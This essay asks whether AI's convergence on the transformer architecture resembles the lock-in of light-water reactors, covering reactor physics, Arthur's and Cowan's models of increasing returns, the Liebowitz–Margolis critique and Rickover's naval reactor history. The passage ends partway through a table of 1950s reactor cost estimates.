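# The Light-Water Reactor as a Precedent for Lock-in to an AI Architecture

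## What is a light-water reactor, and what is being compared with AI?

A light-water reactor is a nuclear reactor that uses ordinary water both to carry heat out of the core and to slow neutrons down so that the nuclear reaction keeps going. Most nuclear power stations have one. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, estimates in its guide *Nuclear Power Reactors* that about 85% of the world's nuclear electricity comes from reactors derived from designs for submarines and large naval ships.

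The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water won because the US Navy's early backing gave it a head start and rival reactors reached the civilian market too late to catch up, not because it was the best design. In artificial intelligence, most large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, share one design, the transformer, which researchers published in 2017 for translating between languages. Companies now train ever larger versions of it on chips that suit it well. AI may be settling on the transformer much as the power industry settled on light water, through early success and accumulated investment, without anyone having established that no better design was available. Cowan could be wrong about reactors, and the likeness could be shallow. Judging either point takes some knowledge of how reactors and transformers work.

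### How a reactor makes heat

A nuclear power station makes steam to drive a turbine, much as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the rarer of the two main forms of uranium. The nucleus absorbs the neutron, becomes unstable and usually breaks into two fragments, each with around half the mass. The fragments stop within a microscopic distance in the solid fuel, and their energy of motion turns into heat. Each fission yields about 50 million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom in a coal furnace (about 200 million electronvolts compared with about 4, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Physics of Uranium and Nuclear Energy*).

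Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, 2.45 on average. If exactly one of them splits another nucleus, the reactor runs at steady power. Power rises if more than one does, and the reaction dies away if fewer do. Operators control this by sliding rods that contain a neutron absorber, such as boron or cadmium, in and out of the core. They can do this only because a small fraction of the neutrons, 0.66% for uranium-235, emerges late, from fission fragments that take up to a minute or so to decay. Without that delay, power would rise or fall faster than any control system could respond.

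The coolant is the fluid that circulates through the core and carries away heat. It has to keep doing so after the reaction stops, because the fission fragments go on decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6.5% of full power at shutdown and about 1.5% an hour later. That is still enough to melt the core of a light-water reactor if cooling fails, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

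The moderator is the material that slows neutrons. Neutrons leave a fission at around 20,000 kilometres a second and seldom split uranium-235 at that speed. They are far more likely to split it at about 2 kilometres a second. A neutron slows by bouncing off other nuclei, and light nuclei slow it best. *What is a nuclear moderator?*, on the educational site What is Nuclear, compares the neutron to a ping-pong ball, which loses little speed when it hits a bowling ball and a lot when it hits another ping-pong ball.

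A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both its coolant and its moderator, the material that slows neutrons. If the water boils off, the reactor loses its moderator and the chain reaction slows down, although decay heat remains. Engineers do not class the Soviet RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, as a light-water reactor, because ordinary water cools it but graphite does most of the moderating. When water boils in an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons while less water remains to absorb them, so the reaction can speed up.

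### Why ordinary water needs enriched uranium

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons cannot split and which absorbs neutrons, especially at certain intermediate speeds. No amount of natural uranium will sustain a chain reaction by itself. The neutrons have to slow down away from the fuel, so reactors hold uranium in thin rods with moderator between them.

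Of the 2.45 neutrons from a fission, one must cause the next fission, so the reactor can lose at most 1.45. Some escape from the core, and uranium-238 absorbs many. The reactor's structure and the moderator absorb others. Ordinary water slows a neutron in about 20 collisions, compared with 36 for heavy water and 115 for graphite, according to *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a teaching text on Canadian reactors. But a molecule of ordinary water is 664 times as likely to absorb a slow neutron as a molecule of heavy water, and 195 times as likely as a carbon atom in graphite. That loss makes a chain reaction impossible with natural uranium.

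Light-water reactors use enriched uranium to make up for the neutrons that the water absorbs. Enrichment is a physical process that raises the proportion of uranium-235, commonly to between 3.5% and 5%, so that slow neutrons split enough nuclei to sustain the chain reaction.

Heavy water avoids the problem because its hydrogen is deuterium, whose nucleus already holds a neutron and rarely absorbs another. However, it makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water, according to Cowan, and separating it takes a lot of energy. Graphite also absorbs few neutrons, but it works with natural uranium only if the uranium is in metal form. Most reactors use uranium oxide, a ceramic that withstands corrosion and radiation better than the metal does. Natural uranium oxide can sustain a reaction only with heavy water as the moderator.

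The choice of moderator therefore also affected which industries a country needed. A country that wanted light-water reactors needed enrichment plants or a supplier that had them. Canada chose heavy water because it did not want to build enrichment plants or the facilities to make large pressure vessels, as the nuclear engineer Nick Touran explains in *CANDU reactors*.

### The competing designs

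**Pressurized-water reactors** keep their water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it stays liquid at 325°C. This water heats a second circuit, where steam forms and drives the turbine. The design began as a submarine power plant, and it has been the predominant type since the 1970s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

**Boiling-water reactors** run at about half that pressure and let the water boil in the core, so that steam goes straight to the turbine. This removes the second circuit, but the steam carries short-lived radioactivity, so the turbine needs shielding, which costs about as much as the simpler layout saves. The two kinds of light-water reactor together make up 373 of the 438 power reactors in the association's table of operable plants, and about 91% of their capacity.

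**Gas-graphite reactors**, the first choice of Britain and France, use carbon dioxide as coolant and graphite as moderator. The early British ones, the Magnox stations, ran on natural uranium metal, and the last closed at the end of 2015. Their successors, the advanced gas-cooled reactors, use enriched uranium oxide. The World Nuclear Association's *2009 WNA Pocket Guide* (2009) lists a typical gas-graphite core as 14 metres across and 7.6 metres high, compared with 3.4 metres across and 4.2 metres high for a pressurized-water reactor, so its volume is about thirty times as large. This bulk is a serious problem in a submarine, though it matters little on a coastal site.

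**Heavy-water reactors**, mainly the Canadian CANDU and Indian designs derived from it, use heavy water as moderator and usually as coolant. The fuel sits in several hundred pressure tubes, and operators can replace it without shutting the reactor down. These reactors get more energy from each kilogram of mined uranium than other conventional designs, but produce more used fuel. Refuelling during operation also suits the production of plutonium for weapons, and John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International that this helped both gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors get an early start.

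**Sodium-cooled fast reactors** have no moderator and run on fast neutrons, usually with plutonium in the fuel. They turn uranium-238 into more plutonium, which lets them get more than 60 times as much energy from the original uranium as ordinary reactors do. Liquid sodium suits them because it slows neutrons very little and boils only at 883°C at atmospheric pressure, but it burns in air and reacts with water to give off hydrogen. These reactors are also expensive to build.

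**High-temperature gas reactors** combine helium coolant with graphite. Their fuel particles are less than a millimetre wide and have carbon and silicon carbide coatings that hold up beyond 1,600°C. Designers hope to heat the gas to as much as 950°C, enough for industrial processes that need more than the roughly 350°C a light-water reactor reaches. But helium carries little heat, because at 75 atmospheres a cubic metre of it absorbs only about 20 kilojoules for each degree of warming, compared with 4,000 for water. China has one small plant in operation, and the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists a 600-megawatt model for a site at Xuwei.

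**Molten-salt reactors** use melted fluoride or chloride salts, and in many versions the fuel itself dissolves in the salt. Fluoride salts boil at around 1,400°C, so the reactor can run very hot without high pressure, and they hold as much heat as water. None of the operable plants is a molten-salt power station. The best-known example is an experiment that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran in the 1960s.

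| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Fuel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium oxide | Hualong One, China |
| Boiling-water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium oxide | BWRX-300 at Darlington, Canada (under construction) |
| Gas-graphite | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium metal; enriched oxide in later British plants | Wylfa, UK (closed 2015) |
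| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium oxide | Rajasthan 7, India |
| Sodium-cooled fast | Liquid sodium | None | Plutonium and uranium oxides | BN-800, Russia |
| High-temperature gas | Helium | Graphite | Enriched uranium in coated particles | HTR-PM, China |
| Molten-salt | Molten fluoride or chloride salt | Graphite, or none | Often uranium fluoride dissolved in the salt | Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, US (1960s) |

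### Neural networks, transformers and the chips that run them

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. In a language model, the incoming numbers represent words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each one that might come next.

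A training program sets the parameters, which start out random. It feeds the network text, compares the network's prediction with the word that came next, calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and makes a small adjustment. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

A neural network's architecture specifies which computations the network performs and how they connect. Engineers choose it before training, which then sets the values of the network's parameters. Two models with the same architecture can differ enormously in ability because one has more parameters or was trained on better data. At first sight, an architecture is the closest thing in AI to a reactor type.

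The transformer is one such architecture. Before 2017 the leading language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, so each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Some also used attention, which let the network look back at whichever words it needed. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Large Language Models* (2023) traces attention to translation research in 2014, which aimed to avoid compressing a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention but dropped both recurrence and convolution, the other common method, which slides a small filter along neighbouring words.

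In simplified terms, an attention network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares the word's query with the key of every word in the passage, scoring each pair by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. In "the reactor shut down because it was overheating", a well-trained network can give "reactor" a large weight when it processes "it". A transformer is a stack of attention steps, each followed by a plain multiply-and-add feedforward layer, with no recurrence, as *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) explains.

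The computer can therefore process every word of a passage at once during training. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so a thousand words require a million comparisons and two thousand require four million.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two translation tasks. From English to German it scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output overlaps with human translations. That was more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, and the design took much less time to train. It also did well at parsing English sentences into their grammatical structure. These results could not show that the design would be the best one for general-purpose AI, which it has since come to be used for.

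Scaling means improving models by training them with more computation, more data and more parameters. Developers still do this, and they now also have trained models use more computation on each answer.

The computation runs on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at the same time. The best known are GPUs, which were first built to draw computer graphics. Neural networks mostly use matrix multiplication, in which one grid of numbers multiplies another, and the chip can compute each entry of the result without waiting for the others. Attention can be computed as a few large matrix multiplications, so a transformer can use most of an accelerator at once. A recurrent network must process one word before starting the next, so it leaves much of the same chip idle.

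## How can a market settle on the worse of two designs?

Cowan's account of reactors applies a model of increasing returns to adoption that the economist W. Brian Arthur built in the early 1980s. In this model, the more people use a technology, the better or cheaper it becomes for the next user. Often this happens because engineers learn from machines in service. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once real ones were flying (Arthur 1983, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*). In other cases the benefit comes from the other users. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge if the lines it connects with use the same one.

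Textbook goods usually have diminishing returns. Norway has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams, and once builders have taken them hydropower gets more expensive, so it shares the market with oil. Under increasing returns, one technology tends to take the whole market. Alfred Marshall guessed in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but he could not work out which firm that would be. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) approaches the problem by following buyers one at a time as they arrive in random order. Four leading journals turned the paper down over six years before the Economic Journal published it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*.

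### Two kinds of buyer in random order

Two designs, A and B, compete to replace an outdated machine. Each buyer has to choose when the old machine wears out and cannot wait. The buyer keeps the new machine for good and gets no benefit from later improvements to the design. Nobody owns either design, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Every buyer knows the current payoff of each design and chooses the higher one. An outside observer knows all of this but not the order in which the buyers will arrive.

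In Arthur's notation, an R buyer gets a + r·n from design A, where a is A's basic value to that buyer, n is the number of people who have already adopted it, and r is the value each of them adds. The formula for B has the same form. Suppose each buyer's favourite design has a basic value of 10 and the other 8, and each past adoption adds 0.5 to that design's total value. Here is one possible run.

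| Buyer | Type | Earlier buyers of A | Earlier buyers of B | A would pay | B would pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | R | 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 8 | A |
| 3 | S | 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | B |
| 4 | R | 2 | 1 | 11 | 8.5 | A |
| 5 | R | 3 | 1 | 11.5 | 8.5 | A |
| 6 | R | 4 | 1 | 12 | 8.5 | A |
| 7 | R | 5 | 1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | A |
| 8 | S | 6 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 | A |

Buyer 8 would have preferred B in an empty market but takes A, because six people have already improved it. An S buyer chooses A when 8 plus half of A's past adoptions exceeds 10 plus half of B's, which happens when A is more than four adoptions ahead. If A is exactly four ahead, the payoffs tie, and the example assumes that buyers then take their own favourite. Once A leads by five, both types buy it, and each purchase widens the lead, so no later buyer has a reason to choose B. This is lock-in, in which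 a technology stays dominant because nobody would benefit from switching alone. B locks in the same way if it gets five ahead.

Until A's lead reaches one of those two points, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower it by one, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* calculates the odds with the standard mathematics of the gambler's ruin. When A leads by x in this example, its chance of taking the whole market is (x + 5)/10. That chance is 50% at the start, 60% with a lead of one, and 90% with a lead of four. On average, the market locks in after 25 purchases. Economists call such a process path dependent because its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on people's preferences and the merits of the designs.

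A sponsor who places the first five orders for A therefore decides the market, because every later buyer takes A, including the S buyers who would otherwise have chosen B. The sponsor need not care about the market and might want the five machines for some private purpose. Two early orders would not decide the market, but they would raise A's chance of winning it from 50% to 70%.

Lock-in here depends on increasing returns. If each adoption took 0.5 away from a design's payoff, as when good dam sites run out, buyers would abandon whichever design got more than four ahead, and the market would end up close to an even split whatever order they arrived in. Lock-in also requires the improvement to be large enough. If a design stopped getting better after its third sale, it could gain at most 1.5, which is less than the 2 points by which buyers prefer their favourite, so no lead, however large,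 would make buyers of the other type switch. Arthur allows for this case, in which the gains from experience run out and both designs survive. Cowan's argument therefore depends a good deal on the size of the learning effect in reactors.

### When the loser would have improved faster

In the example so far, A and B are mirror images, so it makes no difference overall which one wins. It does matter if each adoption of B adds 1 to its payoff while each adoption of A still adds 0.5. If a sponsor again orders five of A, the next S buyer gets 10.5 from A and 10 from B, and takes A. After 100 purchases of A, the next R buyer gets 60 from A, and the next S buyer gets 58. If those 100 buyers had taken B, the next R buyer would get 108 from B, and the next S buyer would get 110. But a buyer who tries B after 100 purchases of A gets only 8 or 10, because nobody has improved it.

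Somebody would have to pay for 53 purchases of B before both types of buyer began to choose it unprompted. A modest subsidy would not be enough, since an extra 10 would raise an S buyer's payoff from B to only 20, against 58 from A. Arthur similarly argues that when governments try to keep two such technologies in balance, as with road and rail, small subsidies fail to revive the one that has fallen behind, and large ones can drive out the leader.

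Without the sponsor, B, the better design, would probably have won. The outcome depends on A's sales minus twice B's. Each sale of A raises this number by one, and each sale of B lowers it by two. A locks in at plus five, and B at minus five or below. Starting from zero with buyers arriving at random, A has a 12/143 chance of winning with these numbers, or about 8%, whereas five orders for A from a sponsor at the start lock it in every time.

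Arthur's 1989 article also includes a case with identical buyers and no randomness. The first buyer would get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B. B's payoff would rise faster with adoption and overtake A's after thirty adoptions, but no one ever chooses B. The buyers' order of arrival makes no difference because they are identical, so this is lock-in without path dependence. A wins because its payoff is higher at the start and each buyer considers only the payoff at the time of purchase.

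### An unlucky first trial

In Arthur's model, buyers know exactly how much they would gain from each design. Early buyers of a new technology seldom do, and *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) studies how people choose when they have to learn by trying. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem from probability theory named after the slot machine. The player faces several arms with different, unknown chances of paying out and wants the largest total winnings, counting later winnings for less than earlier ones. Each pull can win money and also gives information about that arm, so a player who stops pulling an arm learns nothing more about it.

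Suppose a government orders one machine a year. The old design always yields a payoff of 4. Engineers think the new design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, it yields 10 in half of its trials and nothing in the rest, averaging 5, which is more than the old design. If it is flawed, it always yields nothing. The government values a payoff at 90% of the same payoff a year earlier.

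A private buyer would never choose the new design, because its expected payoff on a first trial is only 2.5. The government can look further ahead. Staying with the old design forever is worth 40. A trial of the new one has a 25% chance of success. Success would bring 10 now and prove the design sound, for a total of 55 over time. If the trial fails, the government can return to the old design, for a total of 36. The expected value of a trial is therefore 40.75, slightly more than 40, so one trial is worth making.

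If that trial fails, the chance that the new design is sound drops from a half to a third. By the same arithmetic, a second trial would then be worth about 39.2, less than the 40 from stopping, so the best policy is to stop. But a sound design fails its first trial half the time, so even a government that reasoned perfectly would abandon the new design in half of the cases where it was better. The government would never discover the mistake, because it would never order another trial.

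The old design's payoff is certain in this example, so nothing could send the government back. In Cowan's model both designs are uncertain, and a run of bad results with the favourite could revive the other. His doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (1987), adds learning from use and shows that it eventually rules out such a return. With these increasing returns, a central authority reaches a point, which it would never reach without them, at which it knows that a design is out for good, and one design takes the whole market. The authority does better on average than a free market, but even control of every purchase cannot guarantee that the better design wins.

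Cowan's simulations also suggest that stronger learning effects make the market lock in earlier and make it more likely to lock in the inferior design. In Arthur's model, if each adoption adds 1 instead of 0.5 for both designs, a lead of three is enough for lock-in, which happens after nine purchases on average instead of 25. Earlier lock-in leaves buyers less time to find out what the designs are worth.

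### Three degrees of path dependence

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, accept that early choices have lasting effects, but they deny that this shows markets make mistakes somebody could have corrected. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguish three degrees of path dependence and argue that evidence for the weaker two is often mistaken for evidence of the strongest. They illustrate all three with the rival videocassette formats of the 1970s, VHS and Sony's Beta.

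In first-degree path dependence, an early event decides the outcome, but nobody is worse off for it. If VHS and Beta were equally good, an accident may have given VHS the market, but people would have been no better off with Beta. To establish this kind of path dependence, a historian has to show only that the early event decided the outcome.

Second-degree path dependence involves a loss that becomes visible only in hindsight. Perhaps Beta had more room to improve, but nobody could have known that when people were buying their first recorders, so the buyers made no error. To show that the rejected design was better, a historian has to compare costs and performance using what people learned later. The government that dropped a sound design after one unlucky trial is another example.

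A third-degree case is a loss that people could have avoided at the time. Someone knew, or could have found out, that the other design was better by more than it would cost to choose it, and people had a workable way of getting it but did not take it. To show this, a historian needs records of what the decision-makers knew, a feasible arrangement that would have led to the better choice, including its administrative costs, and a reason why nobody adopted it. Evidence that the winner turned out badly is not enough. The claim can also concern the present, if switching now would bring more than it costs and people still do not switch.

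Liebowitz and Margolis classify Cowan's bandit model as third-degree path dependence, because a planner who counted the value of experiments could do better than separate buyers. That classification fits the private buyers in the example above, who never try the new design, but not the planner's bad luck, which no one could have avoided.

They then ask how Arthur's market could produce an avoidable loss. Suppose A's payoff starts at 10 and B's at 4, and all users share in later improvements, as owners of compatible recorders do. If buyers know the payoffs and expect more than thirty adoptions, they can all see that B will be better, and everyone choosing B is a stable outcome. If nobody knows the payoffs, any loss is visible only in hindsight. An avoidable loss requires both buyers who see only their own immediate payoff and someone better informed who fails to profit from knowing more.

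Everyone choosing A is also a stable outcome, because a buyer who switched to B alone would get a payoff of only 4. Which outcome occurs then depends on what buyers expect others to do, and Arthur's 1989 article shows that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse.

Ownership is the other remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis propose. They compare the two technologies to two towns that become more attractive as firms move in. A landowner in the better town can offer the first arrivals low rents and recover the money from later ones. That landowner can afford larger discounts than one in the worse town, because the better town will eventually create more wealth. A patent owner can do the same with a technology. Arthur had considered patents in 1983 and thought them only a partial solution. A narrow patent is easy to get around, while a broad one, such as a patent on all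 steam propulsion, discourages other people from exploring the field. The remedy also works only if the better design has an owner with enough money, and if only the worse design has a rich sponsor, ownership helps that design instead.

The history of video recorders supports the critics. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* cites VHS as an inferior system that won by lock-in, but Liebowitz and Margolis found little sign that it was inferior. Sony's Beta had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then, in 1977, RCA brought out a VHS machine that buyers preferred because it could record for four hours, compared with Beta's two. VHS was outselling Beta within months, and by mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one. Consumer Reports judged the VHS picture better in two of its reviews and Beta's in one, and found no difference in a fourth.

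This is a single case, though, in which large companies owned both formats and households chose with their own money. Liebowitz and Margolis describe the protections of a market, so we can learn much less from them about a design whose early orders came from a government with other purposes, as Cowan describes for light water.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the worse design won if nobody developed the losing one. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have beaten petrol cars with the same development, citing a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine could match the weight of an ordinary car's engine with fuel costs no higher. Liebowitz and Margolis answer a similar claim about electric cars by saying that nobody can know what engineers would have learned from decades of work on them. They call this hypothetical path dependence and regard it as impossible to prove or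 refute. Cowan needs such a comparison because his 1990 article defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the only one to survive. Operating records from the reactors that were built can supply part of the answer, but they cannot show how much a design with few orders would have improved with many.

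## How did a submarine reactor become the first American power station?

Cowan used reactors as a historical example of increasing returns. If Cowan is right that light water won because of its head start in submarines, then the Navy chose it for reasons that had little to do with cheap electricity, and a power station later adopted it without a strong economic case.

Much of the evidence comes from two historians at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled American reactor development. For *Nuclear Navy*, Hewlett and Duncan (1974) drew on Navy and Commission files, including secret ones. Cowan cites their work for parts of his story, so their agreement with him is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the book's central figure, suggested that they write it and checked the manuscript for factual errors, but he had no say over its conclusions.

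### What a submarine needed

Diesel engines need air, so submarines of the 1940s ran on batteries when deep underwater. An American boat could keep up about 10 knots for about an hour on batteries, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the first nuclear submarine. A reactor needs no air, but the Navy had another candidate, a German engine that burned diesel fuel with oxygen from hydrogen peroxide and was expected to sustain 25 knots for six hours. In early 1949 the officers responsible for ship design still preferred engines of this kind, along with better diesels, to nuclear power.

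The Navy's first nuclear plans did not involve water. In 1945 Philip Abelson of the Naval Research Laboratory sketched a submarine reactor cooled by a liquid mixture of sodium and potassium. The next year Rickover, then a captain, went to Oak Ridge with a small naval team to help design a power reactor, never built, that was cooled by helium and moderated by beryllium, a light metal.

The requirements of a submarine soon narrowed the choice of reactor. The heaviest part of the power plant is the shielding that protects the crew from radiation, and a smaller reactor needs less of it. A small core needs highly enriched uranium, which bomb makers also wanted, so the designers had to use as little as they could. They therefore looked for a compact core with structural materials that absorb few neutrons. They also wanted a reactor whose power would stay steady, since nobody had much experience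 controlling one.

Gas did badly by these standards. It carries heat poorly, and the metals of the late 1940s could not withstand the temperatures needed to compensate, so the reactor and steam equipment would have been too large. Sodium carries heat very well and makes steam hot enough for a modern turbine. But it reacts with air, so the pipework had to be completely leak-proof, and engineers would have had to develop new versions of almost every piece of equipment.

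Ordinary water allowed a small core, and leaks were not a serious problem. Industry had also been making pumps, valves and boilers for water for decades. But the water had to stay under high pressure, and its steam was too cool for a modern turbine, so the plant would turn less of its heat into motion. Manufacturers had to start from twenty-year-old turbine specifications and improve them with newer materials.

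The Navy rejected gas cooling because of its bulk, but this was a poor reason for a utility to reject it, since bulk matters much less on land, where a plant's owner cares more about wasted heat. Industry's long experience with water, which did not come from the Navy, was useful both at sea and on land.

### Rickover's choice in 1949

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 the Navy could not develop a reactor by itself. Rickover got around this by heading both nuclear power in the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the naval reactors branch at the Commission. He could draft a letter from the Commission asking the Navy to act, and then the Navy's approval. His superior at the Commission was Lawrence Hafstad, a physicist who directed all its reactor development. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, under the physicist Walter Zinn, was to supply the basic design, and Westinghouse was to turn it into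 a working plant.

Harold Etherington, an engineer, ran the naval work at Argonne. He had just finished the most detailed study yet of a submarine reactor, a pressurized-water design, and he thought water was the most promising approach. He still wanted to examine the other basic types in outline. He expected to finish this by September 1949 and to start designing a prototype in late 1950.

Rickover thought that without a fixed goal Argonne would drift into years of research on every kind of reactor, and that Westinghouse might follow. So he asked Argonne which approach would be best if it had to choose immediately. Zinn replied on 21 March 1949 that, based on existing knowledge, the water-cooled approach was best. Hewlett and Duncan remark that "Rickover could have expected no other answer."

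The wording of the question favoured water, because Argonne's engineers had already studied it most. In the terms of a multi-armed bandit problem, Rickover chose the arm that looked best on current information and gave up what further study would have taught him. He also knew that the decision would be hard to undo. No other company could have taken on the work at the speed he wanted, so once Westinghouse had committed to water, changing the design would have delayed the Navy by years.

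Still, Rickover overruled the experts only about timing. Etherington expected the other studies to confirm his preference for water, and nothing in Hewlett and Duncan's account suggests that the studies would have reversed it. The Navy also did not drop every alternative at once. General Electric continued with sodium at its Knolls laboratory in New York State, and another manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, was studying helium. According to the Naval Submarine League, an association of supporters of the submarine force, the Navy's work on gas ended in 1949.

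### *Nautilus* and *Seawolf*

Water might still have proved unsuitable, because nobody knew whether radiation in the core would break too much of it down into hydrogen and oxygen, or whether any fuel casing could survive hot water and radiation together. Tests at Argonne and Oak Ridge showed that the breakdown was manageable. For the casing, researchers chose zirconium, a metal that absorbs few neutrons and resists corrosion, and Rickover rushed it into large-scale production. Later water reactors could draw on the same zirconium industry and research.

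Westinghouse and the shipbuilder Electric Boat put the prototype, called Mark I, inside a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert, with a tank of water around it to imitate the sea. It first sustained a chain reaction on 31 March 1953 and produced power two months later. The Navy had saved about two years by ordering the submarine itself in 1951, before the prototype had run, and by making the two reactors almost identical. USS *Nautilus* went to sea on 17 January 1955. The whole effort cost about $200 million.

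On its first long cruise, *Nautilus* travelled 1,300 miles underwater in 84 hours, about ten times as far as any submarine had gone without surfacing. In exercises that summer against an aircraft carrier and several destroyers, it could find the ships at great range while they could not detect it. After these results, the Navy had little reason to go back to diesel submarines.

The Navy's second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, originally used a sodium-cooled reactor. The Commission had decided to develop this type as a backup because so much about water was uncertain, and General Electric built a prototype and then the ship's reactor. The Navy later replaced *Seawolf*'s sodium reactor with a pressurized-water one. General Electric also switched to water for its next naval plant, which powered the submarine *Triton* on an underwater voyage around the world in 1960.

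This is about as close to a fair test as the history offers, since the sodium design had the same customer, a strong manufacturer and substantial funding. It supports Rickover's judgement about submarines but is weaker evidence about power stations, which have more room for the extra equipment that sodium needs.

The naval programme also determined which reactors American manufacturers knew how to build. Westinghouse and General Electric both had engineers with years of water-reactor experience, and a contract for a small submarine, *Tullibee*, brought a third company, Combustion Engineering, into the field. Cowan counts 13 nuclear ships launched by the end of 1960 and another 33 under construction.

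### From aircraft carrier to power station

The first civilian plant grew out of a reactor that the Navy wanted for an aircraft carrier. Rickover had assigned the design to Westinghouse in 1952. Because a carrier needs far more power than a submarine, some officials suggested that the same reactor could also supply electricity and make plutonium for bombs. Rickover resisted because a carrier should go as long as possible without refuelling, whereas plutonium for weapons has to come out of the reactor early, and a power station's reactor does not need to be as rugged as a ship's.

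The new Eisenhower administration wanted to save money, and on 22 April 1953 the National Security Council cancelled the carrier reactor. It had also decided to cancel the Commission's only other experimental power project, which used sodium as coolant and graphite as moderator. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who had long supported Rickover, proposed that the Commission save the carrier project by turning it into a civilian power station. Cowan describes this as a fallback for Rickover, who wanted to continue work that would yield useful information for a future carrier.

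The Council accepted the idea in May but offered only $7.9 million for research and nothing for construction. The pressure to build came from Congress. Sterling Cole, the Republican chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called it folly to spend over a billion dollars on atomic weapons and not begin a single peacetime power plant. Some Democrats wanted a government plant to stop a few large companies from monopolizing a new source of energy.

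Hafstad thought Rickover should not have the project. Stuart McLain, who ran the Commission's work on reactors for making plutonium, had suggested spending a few months comparing designs first. Argonne was already studying reactors that used light or heavy water. McLain thought a comparison might lead to a much larger plant than the one Rickover planned, and that only a large plant could produce electricity at close to the cost of coal. Hafstad also feared that Rickover would change the carrier design as little as possible and leave the national laboratories and private companies with almost nothing to do.

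The commissioners met without their staff on 16 June 1953 and kept no record of the discussion. They gave the job to Rickover's branch and told it to follow the carrier design and use pressurized light water. Hafstad's side tried again on 9 July, when a new chairman, Lewis Strauss, reopened the question. Rickover replied that nobody could yet make a pressure vessel for a plant of the size they wanted.

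During that meeting a courier delivered a letter from Cole, who wrote that the Commission would probably get $7 million to start construction, but that the Joint Committee would be concerned about too much emphasis on the Navy. Murray suspected that this was a ploy by the power industry to keep the project away from Rickover. He asked whether the Commission or the Joint Committee was running the country's atomic energy programme, and his colleagues voted to confirm their decision, a vote that had little to do with the merits of water.

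Objections continued through August. Scientists from the national laboratories disliked spending nearly all the money for power reactors on a design that promised no great advance. Even the Secretary of the Navy told Strauss that the Navy wanted no part of a project without a military purpose. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the main objection was to Rickover, because everyone expected him to dominate the project and nobody would be able to remove him.

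The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device on 12 August, after the commissioners had chosen water, so the test cannot explain their choice, but it did add to the urgency. Murray wanted to announce the power station as a peaceful answer to the test. When he announced it in Chicago that October, he told utility executives that civilian nuclear power mattered as much as thermonuclear weapons in the race with the Soviet Union. Haste helped the design that was furthest along, whatever its long-term prospects.

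Cowan writes in a footnote that the Commission wanted to do more research before building the plant but was overridden. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, the Commission's staff wanted the research and the commissioners turned them down. An official 1958 volume, quoted by Davis (2014) in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, describes a consensus between the Commission and the Joint Committee. But Westinghouse, Rickover's branch and the utility that ran the plant produced that volume, and they had little reason to dwell on the disagreement.

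Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish losses that only hindsight reveals from losses that people could have avoided. Hafstad's defeat also bears on this distinction, because a workable alternative was available in 1953 and would have meant a delay of a few months. But Hafstad proposed comparing designs and did not claim to know which would win. The decision was an avoidable mistake only if the comparison would have favoured something other than light water.

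### What people knew about cost

Cost estimates from the time do not settle whether it would have. Between 1951 and 1953, groups of manufacturers and power companies studied several designs with the Commission's permission, and Theodore Stern summarized the results in 1954. Cowan reports Stern's figures in a footnote, in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour.

| Design | Estimated cost (mills per kilowatt-hour) |
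|---|---|
| Boiling-water | 6.4 |
| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
| Pressurized-water | 6.8 |
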